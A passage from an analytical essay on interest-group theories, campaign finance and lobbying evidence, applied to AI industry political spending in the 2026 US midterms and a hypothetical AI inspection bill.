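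Other results give more reason for caution. In Goldberg and Maggi's main estimates, organised lobbies represent between 84% and 88% of the population, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's latent groups. *Protection for Sale with Imperfect Rent Capturing* (Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann, 2005) got a lower share after changing an assumption about who keeps the income that trade barriers create, but the weight on welfare stayed large. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) simulated a simpler world in which organised industries get protection whenever imports surge. The standard test gave similar estimates on the simulated data, so it may not be very demanding. Ethier points out that the studies supporting the model didn't check some of its central predictions, such as import subsidies in industries without a lobby.

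The weight a government gives to welfare, *a*, can also change. Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, describe a later version of their model with two parties and two kinds of voter. Knowledgeable voters choose the party whose policies suit them, while campaign spending can sway impressionable ones. Parties give more weight to welfare when more voters are knowledgeable, and less when campaign spending is more effective. Donations could therefore influence a government more on a subject that few voters understand than on tariffs.

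### Quiet issues and loud ones

Schattschneider had put attention at the centre of politics in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He compared political conflict to a street fight with a crowd around it. The result depends less on the two fighters than on which spectators join in, so the losing side has a reason to draw in more people and the winning side has a reason to keep them out. He called the number of people involved the scope of conflict. In the inspection example, developers would rather settle the details in a technical working group, while the bill's supporters would rather argue in front of television cameras.

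*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, examines rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter enormously to company managers and hardly at all to voters. Managers generally got the rules they wanted. Legislators had little to gain from learning the subject, and both they and journalists relied on the managers' expertise. Culpepper argues that when voters care about an issue, politicians can win votes by taking a position of their own, and expertise counts for less.

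But attention isn't random. Voters may notice an issue because an industry is already in trouble, in which case the scandal, rather than the attention, could explain the industry's defeat. Mathisen's finding that attention didn't narrow the gap between rich and poor in Norway also suggests caution, although he compared income groups and Culpepper's claim is about business.

### Power that needs no lobbyist

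Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business would have a privileged position even if it stopped lobbying. Voters hold governments responsible for jobs and growth, but governments in a market economy can't order companies to invest, so they have to offer conditions that companies like. A company that expects a new rule to reduce its profits may cut investment simply because the investment no longer pays.

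Publicity doesn't remove this kind of power, because voters care about jobs too. A minister could defend a weak AI rule in public by pointing to the data centres that a stronger one might drive away.

But Lindblom's argument alone implies that businesses should win more often than they do. Governments have always depended on private investment, yet they passed the taxes and welfare laws that Olson mentions. Structural power must vary with how easily a company can leave and with what officials believe about its plans. An AI developer can move a future data centre to another country more easily than it can give up its American or European customers. A rule that applies to every model sold in a country should therefore be less exposed to this pressure than one that applies only to models trained there.

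### The advantage of wanting nothing done

Because of status quo bias, a bill can fail even if it is likely to pass each stage. Suppose the inspection bill has an 80% chance at each of its five stages, from the committee to the courts, and that the result at one stage doesn't affect the next. Its chance of passing all five is about 33%. If opponents focus all their effort on the committee and cut the bill's chance there to 40%, its overall chance drops to 16%. To get back to 33%, supporters would have to raise its chance at each of the other four stages from 80% to 95%.

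A developer that wants Congress to preempt state laws faces the same obstacle, because it needs a new law. When a technology changes quickly, the bias also affects rules already in force. An inspection rule written for chatbots could stay unchanged while developers move on to products it doesn't cover. Political scientists call this drift, and it can weaken a law without any vote to repeal it.

### Why the majority might win anyway

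The oldest reply is that the public needn't organise if politicians know that it could. David Truman argued in *The Governmental Process* (1951) that officials take account of "potential groups", people who share an interest and would form a group if someone seriously threatened that interest. Olson objected that a threat to the whole group still gives no individual a reason to act. He added that the claim is hard to test, because Truman's followers can always say that the harm wasn't serious if no group appears.

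The objection is strong against the idea that large groups form by themselves, but weaker against Truman's point about anticipation. The unorganised public already votes, but it needs someone to tell it what happened, and an ambitious challenger or a newspaper may have selfish reasons to do so. Stigler expected political parties to play this organising role for very large industries such as farming.

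Another defence of interest groups is that they let strong feelings count for more than weak ones. The political scientist Arthur Bentley held this view, according to the Independent Institute, which gives the example of two people who want something very much and defeat three who mildly oppose it. That may be fair if the two have more at stake in total. But in the AI company example, the citizens together have twice as much at stake as the company and can still lose, because each citizen's share is too small to be worth fighting for.

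The economist Gary Becker argued in 1983 that competition between pressure groups limits waste. Suppose one favour would give an industry $10 million and cost everyone else $11 million, while another would give it the same amount but cost everyone else $30 million. The losers have more reason to resist the second, so the most wasteful favours should be the hardest to win. In Becker's theory, a group's success depends on how well it controls free riding compared with its opponents, and he expected successful groups to be small relative to those who pay for their favours. His argument implies a limit on how much an industry can take from the public, but gives little reason to think that the public will block favours that cost it only slightly more than the industry gains.

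In *Why Democracies Produce Efficient Results* (1989), Donald Wittman argued that economists who trust competition between firms should also trust competition between parties. If a party gives an industry a favour that costs voters more than the industry gains, a rival party can win votes by promising to withdraw it. In his view, voters don't need to study every bill, because they can rely on party reputations and endorsements and discount what lobbyists tell them.

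The high American estimates of *a*, the weight a government gives to general welfare relative to contributions, fit Wittman and Becker better than Stigler. But Wittman's argument depends on the rival party wanting to expose the deal. Grossman and Helpman find in their model that interest groups typically contribute to both parties, which they say matches the evidence from the United States and Israel. A rival that has accepted money from the same developers has less reason to make an issue of inspections.

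### Predictions for a complex technology that suddenly becomes salient

The theories imply different things about the inspection bill, depending on whether voters are paying attention.

| Theory | Few voters follow the issue | Many voters suddenly do |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Developers organise and the public doesn't | The public stays unorganised unless a donor or an existing organisation pays |
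| Stigler | Developers get the rules they want | A law may pass, but it protects established developers from new ones |
| Grossman and Helpman | Contributions count for more | Developers must pay more to stop the bill, if voters have also become knowledgeable |
| Schattschneider and Culpepper | Developers win in committees and working groups | Politicians take over and developers can lose |
| Lindblom | Officials soften rules without being asked | Little changes while officials still fear losing investment |
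| Truman | Officials avoid provoking the public | New groups form and push back |
| Becker | Favours survive if their total cost is low | The bill gains support if people now expect greater harm |
| Wittman | Parties already offer roughly what informed voters want | Parties compete to adopt the popular position |

A sudden rise in the salience of AI would help voters less than the right-hand column suggests, because AI policy is complex. A voter can be very worried about AI and still not know whether a clause on inspectors' access is strong or empty. In Grossman and Helpman's terms, she may care more without becoming more knowledgeable, and then campaign advertising can sway her. Politicians would have to do something visible about AI, but developers would keep much of their influence over the details.

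Slow lawmaking adds another problem. If a bill takes two years to pass and its detailed rules take another two, officials may write those rules after most voters have stopped watching. Culpepper's theory would then imply that the public loses on the rules after winning on the law. But a young industry may have few allies in government when the public first becomes alarmed, and officials who don't yet depend on its products have less to fear from it.

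The contents of a new law would do more to settle the argument between Stigler and Wittman than its passage, since both theories allow a popular law to pass. Stigler's theory would be more plausible if inspection fees were trivial for the leading developers but ruinous for everyone else, and less plausible if the law imposed real burdens on the leaders that they had fought to avoid. To decide between Olson and Truman, one would have to find out whether thousands of ordinary members or a few rich donors were still funding the new groups after the alarm had passed.

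## What do campaign donations and election spending buy?

Grossman and Helpman model a contribution as a payment for policy. But money can also get a donor a meeting with a legislator or win votes for a candidate, and evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. A developer fighting the inspection bill could meet every member of the committee without persuading any of them, or help elect half the committee and still have those members vote for inspections.

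### A meeting with a legislator

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get more access to officials. They worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. These members had all donated to campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this only to some offices, chosen at random. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others. A member of Congress or chief of staff took part in about 12% of cases when the office knew the members were donors, and in about 2% when it thought they were ordinary constituents.

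The offices that knew about the donations were chosen at random, so the donors' other advantages, such as better connections, can't explain the gap. But most donors still didn't get to see the top people. The experiment also involved only one organisation and didn't test whether a meeting changed anyone's vote.

### Votes on election day

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign visited, phoned or wrote to a random group of voters, and researchers compared their choices with those of similar voters it didn't contact. The best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Contact several months before the election changed some minds, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns also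 had some success when they faced a candidate with an unusually unpopular position and worked unusually hard to find the voters who would care about it.

Party labels probably explain much of this. By November most voters know which party they prefer, and a leaflet rarely changes that. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and many are unknown, Kalla and Broockman found that campaigning could persuade people.

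Primaries also have fewer voters. If 80,000 people vote and the leader is 4 points ahead, 1,601 people switching from the leader to the runner-up would change the winner. With 300,000 voters and the same lead, it would take 6,001.

Money could still matter in a close general election, even though the experiments found an average effect of zero. Few of them tested television advertising, where most of the money in large races goes, and they measured persuasion rather than turnout. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022) that a large advantage in television advertising wins some votes, and more in lower-profile races than in presidential ones.

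### Why don't companies spend more?

If donations bought policy cheaply, companies should donate far more than they do. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder raised this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Candidates, parties and groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 federal elections, a tiny sum compared with what the federal government spends and regulates. Most corporate committees gave candidates much less than the legal maximum. The researchers also reviewed about 40 studies of how donations relate to votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four tests, donations had no significant effect or appeared to push legislators away from the donors' position. They concluded that most donations are a way for individuals to take part in politics, and few are investments.

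In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan model an interest group that can promise to support a legislator and also threaten to support her opponent. If the threat works, the group never has to carry it out.

Suppose a developer tells 100 legislators that it will spend $5 million against anyone who sponsors the inspection bill. If 98 decide the bill isn't worth the risk, the developer spends $10 million against the other two. The public record then shows $10 million in two districts and nothing in the 98 where the threat changed a legislator's decision. The threat works only while few legislators defy it, because a developer with $20 million can't spend that much against more than four.

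Chamon and Kaplan's model also predicts that special interests will give mostly to candidates who are likely to win easily, and they found this pattern in House elections from 1984 to 1990. The pattern makes more sense if donors want to influence people who will be in Congress anyway than if they want to change who wins.

The theory is hard to test because a successful threat to spend money leaves little evidence. Low spending could mean that money has little influence, or that politicians avoid provoking the companies that could spend more. One way to distinguish these explanations is to check whether policy changes after a change in how much companies are allowed to spend.

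### Two studies of one court ruling

*Citizens United* ended bans on independent spending by corporations in 23 states. Gilens and colleagues report that independent spending rose by 127% in the affected states for which they had consistent records, compared with 48% in states that had no ban.

The study compared each affected state with a "synthetic" one, a weighted average of unaffected states whose policy had followed a similar path before 2010. It attributed any later difference between the two to the ruling. From 2010 to 2016, the top corporate income tax rate in the affected states was about 4% lower than expected, or about 0.28 percentage points. That would save a company with $100 million of taxable profit about $280,000 a year. The rate was about 8% lower than expected in the eight states that had banned only corporate spending and left unions free to spend.

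Laws on civil lawsuits also moved in business's favour, for example by limiting damages. Gilens and colleagues found no significant change in laws on abortion, guns or the compulsory purchase of land, where companies generally have little at stake. This makes it less likely that the affected states were simply becoming more conservative on everything. But the tax gap across all the affected states became statistically significant only in 2014, four years after the ruling, so other causes could have contributed in the meantime. The 8% estimate is also based on only eight states.

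Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling with data up to 2020 and found no significant effect. They used a simpler method, difference-in-differences, which subtracts the average change in the other states from the average change in the affected ones. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount on average without the ruling.

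Whether the two groups' paths look parallel depends on whether changes are measured proportionally or in percentage points. If one state cuts its tax from 10% to 9% and another from 5% to 4.5%, both cut it by a tenth, but the first cuts it by twice as many points. Slattery and colleagues measured proportional changes because the paths before 2010 were parallel on that measure but not in points. They consider their method more robust and say it avoids the subjective choices made in building synthetic states, but the synthetic method has the advantage of not needing parallel paths.

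The two results are closer than "4% lower" and "no effect" suggest. Slattery and colleagues' best estimate for the top corporate tax rate was a 5% cut, slightly larger than the 4% in the other study, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For most tax rates, they could rule out only cuts larger than 10 to 20%. Their conclusion that the ruling had no effect on tax rates therefore goes further than their evidence, which is also consistent with a small cut.

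The studies do conflict over the states that had banned only corporate spending. Gilens and colleagues found their largest effect there, while Slattery and colleagues report an even more precise estimate of no effect. Slattery and colleagues also found no significant change in other favours that companies might have won, such as subsidies for particular firms and tax rules on past losses, and no noticeable fall in total tax revenue. They did not study lawsuits, so the finding on lawsuits remains unchallenged.

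The evidence suggests that allowing one more kind of spending changed state taxes slightly or not at all. Even if the true effect was zero, money could still influence tax policy. Companies in the 23 states could already lobby, and their executives could already donate, so the bans may never have restrained them much.

### The AI networks of 2026

In the 2026 midterm elections, some campaign spending was aimed at AI policy. It followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as collecting a huge reserve, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation, and giving money to friends in both parties. After Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake publicly claimed credit. Chamon and Kaplan's theory suggests that this claim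 might matter more than the seat itself, because it could make other politicians take the threat of such spending seriously.

Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025, wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

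Public First began a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit. WYSU (2026) describes the nonprofit as opposing federal efforts to freeze state rules without adequate federal safeguards. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. This condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

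Both networks therefore depend on people who have made fortunes from AI or hope to, and neither network's spending measures what voters want. Leading the Future's donors would gain from fewer rules. Anthropic might gain from rules that cost its rivals more, although its leaders may also believe the rules are necessary.

Voters often couldn't tell what the money was for. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto groups' advertisements in the March Illinois primaries only occasionally alluded to their industries. The advertisements mostly focused on promises to fight President Trump and support liberal policies, which gave voters little reason to think about AI regulation. Disclosure also had gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations.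 A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Published totals for the two networks differ because they cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate races |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms |
| Over $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count |

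Sledge took the first figure from federal records, and Stan took the second from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The other two come from a syndicated report in NDTV Profit and add up to $117 million, well above the tracker's $79 million. State races probably explain part of the difference, since Leading the Future alone spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. Advertising about AI in general, rather than about a candidate, could explain more. Public First's figure deserves the most caution because the group supplied it.

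### What a win rate can show

Leading the Future, which wants less regulation, backed 48 congressional candidates. After the election, 41 of them had won, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won. The difference in win rates mainly reflects which races each side entered.

A hypothetical group backs 48 candidates, 40 in safe seats and eight in harder races. Without its help, each candidate in a safe seat has a 95% chance of winning, and each of the others has a 40% chance. The group should expect 38 wins in the safe seats and 3.2 in the harder races, or 41.2 in total, even if its advertisements change no votes. If the advertisements were very effective and raised the chance of winning each hard race to 50%, the expected total would rise only to 42, which is too small a change to detect from the win rate.

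Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A low win rate is also weak evidence of what money buys. Public First's seven losses don't show that its money was useless, because it may have taken more risks.

Fairshake's win rate depended heavily on which races it chose. A spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. The most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

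Spending on safe seats may still be worth the money. If Kalla and Broockman's experiment is a guide, legislators who would have won anyway may be more willing to meet groups that helped them.

### The problem of a landslide

In 2026, voters unhappy with the economy and with Trump swung heavily to the Democrats, who gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). A swing that large further complicates the results because it can make campaign spending look more or less effective than it was.

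Suppose a Republican would normally get 53% of the vote, but a national swing takes away 8 points and a donor's advertisements add 2. She loses with 47%, so the advertisements look like a failure even though they worked. A Democrat who would normally get 47% gains 8 points from the same swing and wins with 55%, so her donors can claim success even if their advertisements did nothing.

The national figures show this pattern. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates that 3% of the general election money from the main Republican Senate super PAC backed winners, compared with 100% of the money from its Democratic counterpart. Better advertisements are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The side with more outside money won 230 (69%) of the 332 races with two candidates and a declared winner, but that doesn't show the money's effect either, because donors like to support probable winners.

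In an extreme case, Elon Musk gave $486 million, according to filings available in early December. Two of the 40 candidates he supported with at least $100,000 won. At least $215 million went to help Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, who got just under 43% of the vote. Musk owns an AI company, but he spent this money to help Republicans in general. The results show that a vast sum can fail to overcome a bad year for the party. They don't show how many votes the money won, or how many it lost when Paxton's opponent made an issue of it.

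The candidate on whom the AI industry spent the most in the general election also lost. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, was defeated by Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", even though Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Reports of the spending range from over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lower figure covers only American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, while the higher one also includes Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the money arrived in the final weeks, when the seat already looked to be in danger, so the spending may have been a response to Graham's weakness rather than a cause of it.

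Public First's successes are also hard to attribute to its spending. Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, who had both written state AI laws, won seats in Congress with its help. Both are Democrats who ran in a Democratic landslide, and several Republicans backed by the network lost. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the swing to the Democrats could have produced much the same results without his group.

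### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most revealing race was a primary, where party labels and the national swing mattered much less. Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent $19 million for him, including about $15 million from Public First, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Sledge's lower total of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks. In June, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who got 39%.

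The result is weak evidence about whose money worked better, because Lasher was the favourite before the vote and the two sides had nearly equal funding. The losing side had more than twice as much AI money, but Lasher also had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. With Leading the Future's $8 million, that made about $18 million on Lasher's side, against about $19 million on the other.

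The attack may even have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in crediting the backlash, and $19 million of support would also have made Bores better known.

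Bores's defeat didn't give Leading the Future a legislator who opposed AI regulation. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the same New York law and supported a pause in building data centres. In his victory speech he said that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI camp. But changing the winner may not have been the main purpose of the spending. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive quoted by Rogelberg, said that such spending is partly meant as a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future signalled that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input becomes a target, while Public First signalled that such a politician can count on support. Bores's loss after $8 million in attacks could deter legislators in other states from writing AI bills, regardless of Lasher's views.

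But after the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. He had given the same amount earlier in the year. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he wouldn't give again. The threat of future spending is weaker when the donors are nervous about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

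The threat of super PAC spending also did not deter every politician. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his primary on the same day that Bores lost. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he then disagreed with its donors and came out in favour of state AI regulations. But these reports would not include politicians who quietly dropped a bill, so the visible cases probably understate the threat.

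### What voters thought about AI

Polls taken around the election seem to contradict each other. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% named AI as the issue that drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

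Both results can be accurate. A voter asked about issues one at a time can call several of them major, but she may name prices or Trump if she has to choose a single reason. The first result means that many voters may dislike a legislator's vote for the AI industry, and the second means that few will choose a candidate on that basis alone.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reported a survey of 1,000 people in which Americans who opposed local data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party loyalty and ideology. Their opposition may have led them to vote Democratic, or they may have already decided to vote Democratic and then adopted their candidates' position on data centres. A single survey can't show which came first.

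### The local votes on data centres

The results were much clearer where people could vote on data centres directly. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and chose new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Other totals differ slightly because they cover other periods. For example, *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count of 46 out of 47 for the year up to that point.

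A few of these votes were bans, as some headlines said, but National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many were narrower. Several apply only to projects that use more than 25 megawatts, or pause construction for a limited time, such as 180 days.

Opponents of data centres won 77% of the vote overall, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article also quotes the group Data Center Resistance as saying that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group is on one side of the dispute, so its figure may be exaggerated. But even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, the side with far more money lost almost everywhere.

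This is the best evidence from 2026 that voters can defeat money, and it fits the theories about attention. People can see a data centre, and they believe it will raise their electricity bills. A local measure also lets them vote on that issue alone, whereas an election for Congress mixes it with hundreds of others. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so opponents of data centres didn't have to persuade a legislature first.

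It's less clear that the result would carry over to the inspection bill, because the harms of an untested model are harder to see than a building and Americans can't vote directly on a federal law. As Stigler would have noticed, these local votes against the industry could also make some of its established companies richer. Existing approvals often have legal protection, and the National Law Review expects data centres already running to face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents.

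### Money that only has to block

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and says it will spend again in 2028. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 of its 100 votes, the number usually needed to bring a bill to a final vote. Opponents therefore need only 41 senators to block a bill, and those senators don't have to defend the industry in public, because they can say they support regulation but not this version of it.

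Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending after these results. He may be right about a vote that makes the news. But legislators have less reason to worry about voters when a committee is deciding how much access inspectors should get, and a donor following the details can still get a meeting.

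## What does lobbying change?

Lobbyists usually meet with legislators who already agree with them. This would be a strange use of their clients' money if lobbying worked mainly by buying votes or changing minds. To explain this, Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help their allies do more of what those allies already want to do.

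Lobbyists can change what a legislator does without changing her mind or paying her, by doing some of the work for her. Suppose a senator dislikes the inspection bill but cares more about farming and veterans. Her office has 40 spare hours this month, and an amendment to weaken the bill would take 30 of them, so she leaves it alone. Then a developer's lawyers bring her a finished draft, a list of colleagues who might vote for it, and an engineer who can answer questions at the hearing. The amendment now takes her office six hours, and she introduces it. Consumer groups can help their allies in the same way, but they usually have fewer lawyers to lend.

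Bankers have publicly helped legislators draft bills. Eric Lipton and Ben Protess reported in *Banks' Lobbyists Help in Drafting Financial Bills* (2013) that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill loosening the rules on derivatives. The bill's sponsors may have wanted looser rules anyway, but Citigroup saved them much of the work of drafting the bill.

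### Connections and expertise

Many lobbyists once worked for the officials they now lobby, and critics call this movement between government and industry the revolving door. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, measures what these connections are worth by comparing the revenue that former Senate staffers generated as lobbyists before and after the US senator they had worked for left office. The senator's departure ends a lobbyist's connection to a serving senator without changing her knowledge of policy, so the comparison helps separate the value of the connection from the value of her expertise.

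"Revolving Door Lobbyists" found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had more seniority or sat on more powerful committees. This is good evidence that clients pay for connections. But the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so clients were also paying for something else, and the study can't show whether the access they bought changed any policy.

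In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi compared lobbyists' connections with their expertise by looking at what happened when legislators changed committees. If a legislator moves from health to defence, a lobbyist who sells health expertise should stay with health, while one who sells access to that legislator should start working on defence. Connected lobbyists did tend to follow their legislators to new subjects. The researchers also found a group of specialists whom even legislators of the opposite party listened to, but connections brought in extra money more consistently than expertise did.

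An AI company that hires a former safety official may gain both her knowledge of how the testing rules work and her connections to the people who enforce them. The prospect of the job could also affect her behaviour while she is still in government. She might go easy on a future employer, or she might write demanding rules to show how well she understands the subject. Neither study measures this effect.

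### Why the bigger budget often loses

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, tested whether the side that spends more on lobbying usually wins. It found that money and other resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The researchers identified 98 issues by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had been working on. They then interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues for about four years. Policy didn't change on around 60% of the issues.

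One reason is that most sides were coalitions of rich and poor groups. Another is status quo bias, which let defenders of existing policy win most of the time, even against well-funded opponents. But Baumgartner and colleagues pointed out that existing policy already reflects earlier victories by wealthy groups, so a study of proposed changes starts after much of their influence has happened.

Comparing outcomes with and without lobbying can also mislead, because companies lobby hardest when they are in trouble. Suppose a company ignores bills it has a 90% chance of defeating anyway and lobbies against bills it has only a 30% chance of defeating. If lobbying raises the 30% to 40%, it works, but the company still defeats a much smaller share of the bills it lobbies against than of the bills it ignores. Something similar may be happening with AI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending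 amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a scramble to negotiate after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, which led to its models going offline. A simple comparison would show high spending alongside a bad outcome and could make the lobbying look useless.

### A profitable bet that rarely decides a bill

Suppose the inspection bill would cost a developer $500 million and has a 30% chance of passing. The developer spends $4 million on lobbying and cuts the chance to 28%. Its expected loss falls by $10 million, from $150 million to $140 million, which is a 150% return on the lobbying. It would break even if it cut the chance by only 0.8 percentage points. Yet the same lobbying on each of 100 identical bills would change the result for only about two of them.

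Karam Kang found a similar pattern in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). She collected data on energy policies before Congress in 2007 and 2008 and on the energy sector's lobbying, and estimated a model in which companies on each side choose how much to spend, knowing that others are doing the same. Lobbying had a very small, though statistically significant, effect on a policy's chance of enactment, but the average return was over 130%. The estimate assumes that companies spend sensibly, so it would be less reliable if they often misjudge what lobbying achieves.

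Some published returns are much higher. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz studied a 2004 law that let American companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate. They calculated that companies that lobbied for the tax break gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent. But they chose a campaign that had succeeded, whereas Kang's data included policies that failed, so their figure is likely to overstate the return on lobbying in general.

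The invented example also shows why Kang and Baumgartner can both be right. In a sample of 98 bills that each have a 30% chance of passing, luck alone would typically change the number that pass by four or five. Lobbying that lowers each bill's chance by two percentage points would reduce the number by about two. Nobody could detect that effect by counting wins, even though it was worth millions to each company.

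Small effects can also add up. If ten companies each took two percentage points off the bill's chance of passing, it would fall from 30% to 10%, and their lobbying would decide the result in one case out of five. The combined effect is probably smaller, because ten lobbyists making the same argument aren't ten times as persuasive as one, and the bill's supporters lobby too.

### What AI companies report spending

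US companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports. The figures below cover different quarters, so they are only a rough ranking.

| Company | Quarter | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Amazon | October–December 2025 | $4.6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | April–June 2026 | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | April–June 2026 | $2.69 million |
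| Nvidia | July–September 2026 | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $1.53 million |

The Meta figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and the Amazon figure from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Axios also reported the amounts for Google and Microsoft. The other three figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

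Meta's spending is very large but has barely grown since the same quarter of 2025, when it was $5.8 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Newer companies are catching up. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) put its spending in the third quarter of that year at $50,000 or more. Three years later it spent about 40 times that minimum. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in early 2026, which Fortune (2026) calculates is one for every two members of Congress.

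The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that the last three companies in the table spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. Their amounts in the table add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. The tax definition can include state lobbying, which makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't obviously explain the extra $1.7 million.

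By any of these counts, the companies spend little compared with what they have at stake. Infobae puts Nvidia's market value at about $6 trillion. At its third-quarter rate, Nvidia would spend about $8.6 million a year on lobbying. If that lobbying persuaded the government to relax export controls enough to raise Nvidia's value by 0.001%, shareholders would gain about $60 million. OpenAI's reported lobbying spending for the first nine months of 2026 was $3.75 million, less than a sixth of what its president gave to a super PAC network.

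### What the filings leave out

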